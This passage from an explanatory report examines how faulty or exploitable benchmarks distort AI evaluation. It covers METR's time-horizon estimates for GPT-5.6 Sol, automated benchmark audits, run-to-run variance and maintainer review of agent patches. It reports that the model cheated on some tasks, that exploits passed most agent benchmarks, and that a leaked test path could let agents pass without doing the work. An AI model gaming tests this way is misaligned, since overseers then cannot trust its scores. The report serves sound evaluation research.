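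| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | |

Each way of handling these runs depends on an assumption about what the model would have done without the shortcut. Counting them as failures assumes the model could not have solved the tasks honestly, and produces false failures if it could. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding them left METR without data on several of the long tasks that determine the horizon, and the upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

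METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. It therefore concluded that the model did not meet the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions. METR also thinks the wording of the tasks and the scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so clearer rules might have produced a more usable result.

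### Longer tasks and human judges

Repairing tasks cannot make up for a lack of hard ones. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Its next large update came on 20 November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results on tasks relevant to AI research.

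According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report by MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one new task, models designed AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

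Human judges can recognise a good answer that a scoring script wasn't written to accept, as the maintainers in METR's SWE-bench study could, but they may disagree with one another. METR has seldom timed people on its longer tasks, even those of eight hours, and the estimates it uses instead are less accurate than measured times.

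## Audits of many benchmarks and how often repairs changed the conclusion

Checking a benchmark by hand is slow, as the reviews of SWE-bench and OSWorld showed. In 2026 two research groups used language models to do this. One group checked 168 benchmarks and reported serious faults in more than a quarter of the tasks. A broken task does not always change a score or a ranking, so this figure does not measure how many published conclusions were wrong.

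### How Auto Benchmark Audit inspects a task

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) introduced Auto Benchmark Audit in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. A collector agent downloads a benchmark's code and data and writes a program that lists where to find each task's instructions, tests, reference solution and environment files. An auditor agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, opens those files in a fresh session for each task and looks for gaps between the instructions and the grading requirements.

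Under the marking guide, the auditor imagines five competent developers who receive only the instructions. The task scores 0 if most of them would write something the tests accept, however hard the work is. It scores 1, a minor fault, if they could find a missing detail only by digging through the project's history or guessing between a few standard approaches. It scores 2, a major fault, if even an expert could not work out the detail, or if the tests are too narrow, too broad or aimed at something else. For every fault, the auditor must cite the file that shows it and suggest a repair.

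The Terminal-Bench task install-windows-3.11 requires an agent to run an old version of Windows inside QEMU, a program that simulates a computer, and to let other software send it key presses. QEMU offers several ways to do this. The test uses only one, a connection at /tmp/qemu-monitor.sock, a path that isn't in the instructions. The auditor marked the fault as major, and a human reviewer agreed.

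The auditor can work from the task files alone (static mode) or also read a recorded attempt and its test results (trajectory mode). Recorded attempts expose faults that appear only when the software runs. On eight benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited both ways, reading attempts raised the share of tasks with a major fault by 8.5 percentage points. On average, only 53% of the major faults found in trajectory mode were also rated major in static mode.

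### A quarter of 34,285 tasks

In static mode, the auditor read 34,285 tasks and found a major fault in 25.7% of them and only minor faults in another 15.1%. The audit covered benchmarks that at least two of five recent model releases had cited, and benchmarks in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference.

Many of these benchmarks are sets of questions with no agent involved, so 25.7% is a poor guide to agent benchmarks. The share of tasks with a major fault was 14.1% in coding, 20.6% in tests of agents and tool use, 41.5% in medicine and 42.2% in safety. Some benchmarks came close to 100%, such as PrefCleanBench, a safety benchmark with major faults in 115 of 116 tasks. Such a high rate probably reflects a design choice shared by every task, or a marking guide that doesn't suit the benchmark, rather than 115 separate mistakes.

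For three of the benchmarks, the static results can be set beside counts that other reviewers reached in different ways.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Major fault | Only minor faults | Other reviewers' count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 21 (4%) | 36 (7%) | 82 (OpenAI) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 85 (12%) | 142 (19%) | 200 to 249 (OpenAI) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 5 (6%) | 19 (21%) | 28 (repaired in version 2.1) |
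| OSWorld-Verified | 369 | 60 (16%) | 75 (20%) | |

The auditor's count of major faults is far below the other reviewers' counts. Adding minor faults brings it close to theirs on SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, but it still falls short on SWE-bench Verified. Even where the totals are similar, the auditor and the other reviewers may have flagged different tasks.

### How often the auditor was right

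The best check of the auditor uses changes that Terminal-Bench's maintainers had proposed for 22 tasks without seeing the audit. Wang and colleagues set aside four tasks where the changes only added memory or fixed the reference solution, and split the rest into 21 separate faults. In trajectory mode, with the older Claude Opus 4.6, the auditor found 14 of the 21 exactly and another 3 partly. It found the test in polyglot-c-py that had been rejecting valid solutions, but missed leftover files in fix-git that let agents cheat.

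The team also checked a sample of findings by hand. Reviewers fully agreed with 73% of 56 major findings from static mode and at least partly agreed with 91%. For minor findings, the figures were 63% and 83%. Agreement was higher for trajectory mode on SWE-bench Verified, where reviewers fully agreed with 23 of 25 major findings.

If 73% of all major findings were right, the share of tasks with a major fault would fall from 25.7% to about 19%. But the 56 findings came from 12 well-known benchmarks, and the auditor may be less reliable on obscure ones. It also misses real faults, as the Terminal-Bench comparison showed, so the true share could be higher or lower.

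Wang and colleagues published an example of a finding that the human reviewer rejected. It concerned a task in Toolathlon, a benchmark of office and web work. The task asks for sources on AI models and ranks official pages above other kinds. The auditor claimed that the grader accepted only a user's personal copy of one model's code, so an agent that followed the ranking would fail.

### BenchGuard and false alarms

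A month earlier, in April 2026, Tu and colleagues had released BenchGuard, which gives a language model each task's instructions, reference solution, grader and environment in a single request, to check for contradictions between them. In one task, for example, the instructions asked for a list of drugs as SMILES, a text code for chemical structures, but the grader searched the list for the drug's name.

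BenchGuard sorts faults into four categories with 14 subcategories:

- **Reference solution:** it uses the wrong method, mishandles the data or writes its output in the wrong format.
- **Grader:** this category contains the five faults that Tu and colleagues list for graders, such as favouring one implementation or setting the wrong tolerance.
- **Instructions:** they leave out something essential, contradict another part of the task or ask for the impossible.
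- **Environment:** software is missing or clashes, file paths are wrong, or the task needs more resources than it has.

Auto Benchmark Audit has no separate category for reference solutions and files a wrong answer under the grader.

The fairest test of BenchGuard used 50 bioinformatics tasks from the benchmark BIXBench. Experts had already revised 17 of the tasks, and Tu and colleagues split their revisions into 24 separate faults. Five language models together found 20 of these faults exactly (83.3%), while the best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 13 (54.2%). A second test counted how many of 12 faults in ScienceAgentBench, a set of data analysis tasks, each model found. The benchmark's authors had confirmed all 12, but BenchGuard had originally found them, so this test cannot show which faults it misses.

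Running all five models on the 50 BIXBench tasks cost $14.38 and took under 12 minutes. Auto Benchmark Audit costs about $0.60 per task, or $30 for 50 tasks, because its auditor opens files over many steps.

Pooling the models also produced 383 findings for only 50 tasks, and 272 of them matched none of the experts' revisions. Tu and colleagues sorted through the 272 and considered 24 to be strong signs of a real inconsistency, covering five distinct problems. Much of the rest was general warnings and low-priority clarifications. The sorting took under an hour for 50 tasks but would take days for thousands.

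Wang and colleagues compared the two tools using BenchGuard's own scoring program and ran both on Claude Opus 4.6. The table covers only tasks with known faults.

| | Auto Benchmark Audit | BenchGuard |
|---|---|---|
| BIXBench: known faults found exactly | 15 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| BIXBench: findings that matched no known fault | 8 of 28 | 10 of 31 |
| ScienceAgentBench: known faults found exactly | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
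| ScienceAgentBench: findings that matched no known fault | 13 of 27 | 13 of 31 |

On this evidence the two tools raise about equally many false alarms, and differences of two findings could easily be chance.

Unmatched findings are also an imperfect count of false alarms, because experts miss problems. One BIXBench reference solution silently left out two samples that the instructions did not mention. All five models flagged this omission, which the experts had missed.

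The comparison did not test how often a tool flags sound tasks, which matters when people run it on unfamiliar benchmarks. BenchGuard with Opus 4.6 produced 66 findings, 31 on the 17 revised tasks and 35 on the 33 tasks that the experts had not changed. That is nearly two findings per revised task and about one per unchanged task. A finding is therefore weak evidence that a task is broken until somebody reads it.

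### What happened to scores without the flagged tasks

Wang and colleagues report that dropping flagged tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. These figures are almost certainly percentage points, the unit they use when they chart the same comparison. The leading entries' gains are consistent with this. For example, Sonar's coding agent with Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 79.2% to 90.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a gain of 11.6 points, or 14.6% in relative terms.

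Gains of that size appear only when tasks with minor faults are removed too. When only tasks with major faults are removed, Sonar's agent scores 84.1%, and none of the 15 leading entries gains more than 5.3 points. On Terminal-Bench 2, the 15 leaders gain about 11 points on average when tasks with either kind of fault are removed, and about 6 when only those with major faults are. The auditor defines a minor fault as one a competent developer can overcome with some work, so it is safer to base claims about broken tasks on major faults alone.

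The broad rule also removes many tasks that agents passed. The recalculated SWE-bench Verified scores move in steps of about a quarter of a percentage point, which implies that about 400 of the 500 tasks remained. Sonar's agent had passed 396 tasks, and 90.8% of 400 is about 363, so it had passed roughly 33 of the 100 that the rule dropped. If those 100 tasks were repaired instead of dropped, the agent would score about 85% if it passed 60 of them and about 89% if it passed 80.

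Sonar's agent passed about a third of the dropped tasks but 91% of the rest. That gap could arise because the dropped tasks were broken or because the auditor mistook difficulty for a fault. Wang and colleagues designed the marking guide to ignore difficulty. They also checked whether the auditor in trajectory mode was flagging tasks just because it saw agents fail them. On most of the benchmarks they compared, it flagged at least about as many tasks that agents had passed as it did in static mode, which counts against that explanation.

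They did not directly test whether harder tasks are flagged more often. This could be tested on SWE-bench Verified, where developers estimated how long each task would take. Real faults may also be more common in hard tasks, since 19 of the 28 tasks that Terminal-Bench's maintainers repaired in version 2.1 were hard.

The leaders mostly kept their places. The top three on SWE-bench Verified were the same under both rules, and Codex with GPT-5.5 stayed first on Terminal-Bench 2. Some lower rankings depended on the rule. On SWE-bench Verified, the coding agent Warp rose from 11th to 4th under the broad rule, which counted both kinds of fault, but fell to 15th under the narrow rule, which counted only major ones. On Terminal-Bench 2, ForgeCode with Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second to fifth under the broad rule and stayed second under the narrow one. An agent that passed many of the flagged tasks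 gains less from their removal, whether it passed them through skill, luck or memory.

### How much scores vary between runs

Warp's seven-place rise looks less impressive given how close the scores are. Under the broad rule, the entries from 4th to 15th place score between 88.3% and 87.5%, a spread of about three tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between runs of the same setup. They tested three open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified, using two scaffolds and two randomness settings. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

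The gap between the best and worst of ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored from 21.4% to 26.4% in one scaffold. Scores varied even when the model always chose its most likely next word, because the software and hardware that run a model introduce small differences. Two attempts at the same task usually diverged within the first few percent of their text and could then follow different strategies.

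The standard deviation of a single run's score was often about 1.5 points, so the difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. Two equally good agents would therefore score more than 2 points apart about a third of the time, which makes most of the changes in the middle of the SWE-bench Verified ranking uninformative. The agents in that ranking are stronger than the three models in the experiment and may vary less, but a spread of three tasks is still small.

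Wang and colleagues recalculated every score from the same recorded attempts, so luck does not explain the average gains from dropping tasks. Comparisons that rerun the agents after a repair, such as those between versions of Terminal-Bench, also reflect differences in luck between runs.

Bjarnason and colleagues also measured how much repeated attempts help. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for coding, passed 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five. Rerunning only the failures, up to four times each, would therefore have raised its score by 18.5 points without repairing anything.

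### Passing patches that maintainers would not merge

These audits raise scores when they remove tasks that agents fail. METR's study of SWE-bench Verified instead checked whether patches that passed the tests were good enough. Four active maintainers from three projects (scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest) reviewed 296 patches by AI agents, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written a patch. They reviewed each one much as they would a real contribution, but without the usual automatic checks, and did not penalise it for missing tests.

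Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had accepted years before. The reviewers approved only 68% of these. METR divided the agents' approval rates by 0.68 to adjust for this, so a 34% approval rate becomes an adjusted score of 50%.

The five models passed the tests on about 56% of tasks, but the maintainers would have merged patches on about 21%, a gap of 34.9 points by METR's count. Dividing 21% by 0.68 gives about 31%, which reduces the gap to about 25 points, close to the 24.2 that METR reports.

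The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as inconsistent about AI patches as about human ones. It may be too generous or too harsh. Some maintainers may have recognised the human patches, and those patches had often gone through rounds of feedback that the agents never received.

Subtracting the full 24 points from the benchmark score estimates how often a project could use an agent's patch as it stands. The result understates how often agents fix bugs, because some of the rejected patches did fix the bug but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

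METR also assumed that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 tasks, and they found a valid patch for only one task. This can be consistent with OpenAI's finding of serious faults in 82 of the 500 tasks, because a faulty test rejects a valid patch only if the agent writes one. With only 27 tasks, the true share of tasks where the tests rejected a valid patch could also be as high as about 19%.

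Many benchmarks can also be passed without doing the task. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) showed that automatically written exploits earned near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks.

### Which conclusions changed

The evidence is strongest that repairs change the level of a model's score. GPT-4o on SWE-bench and Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench both gained a lot after human review, but the average effect is smaller. The repairs in Terminal-Bench 2.1 added about 4 points across all agents, less than half of what Wang and colleagues obtained by deleting flagged tasks from version 2.0. Tu and colleagues cite a corrected version of ScienceAgentBench on which some scores rose and others fell.

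Rankings have been more stable. The order of agents hardly changed between Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1, and METR's seven models kept their order when METR revised its tasks. Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a clear exception because it separated Claude Fable 5 from GPT-5.6 Sol, though repaired tasks were not the only cause. Agents with similar scores often change rank, but these changes are hard to interpret because results vary between runs.

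There is less evidence about the trend over time. METR's revised suite shortened the estimated doubling time of its horizons since 2023, but the suite contained new tasks as well as repaired ones. METR's maintainer study is weak evidence of slower progress. The adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score (standard error 5.5). When METR kept only models that were the best at the time, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), and for scikit-learn it reversed. The automated audits do not report trends.

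None of these studies documents a case where repairing a benchmark reversed a safety decision. Auto Benchmark Audit flagged safety benchmarks more often than any other kind, but Wang and colleagues do not connect any of them to a decision about releasing a model. The nearest case is METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, but METR did not base its conclusion about the risk threshold on the disputed time horizon. The lack of documented reversals offers little reassurance, because developers base these decisions partly on internal tests that outsiders cannot audit.

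### Publishing the evidence behind a repaired score

A developer that repairs a benchmark privately can choose the repairs that suit its model. Sonar's agent scores 79.2%, 84.1% or 90.8% on the same 500 attempts, depending on which flagged tasks count. A reader who sees only the last figure cannot tell whether the tester removed 100 tasks because they were broken or because they lowered the score.

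Wang and colleagues warn against this kind of selective exclusion and recommend publishing audit-adjusted scores next to the raw ones. They release each finding with the task's name, the supporting files and the reason for its severity, so that others can check or dispute it. They also give scores under stated exclusion rules rather than publishing a single cleaned leaderboard. They estimate that auditing a 500-task benchmark costs $200 to $400, so cost is a minor obstacle.

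Publishing an audit trail can make a test less reliable. The finding about install-windows-3.11 contains the path that the hidden test requires, so an agent that reads it online, or a model that later trains on it, could pass by knowing the path. Maintainers can avoid this by changing the test to accept any working connection before they release the finding, so that knowing the path gives no advantage.
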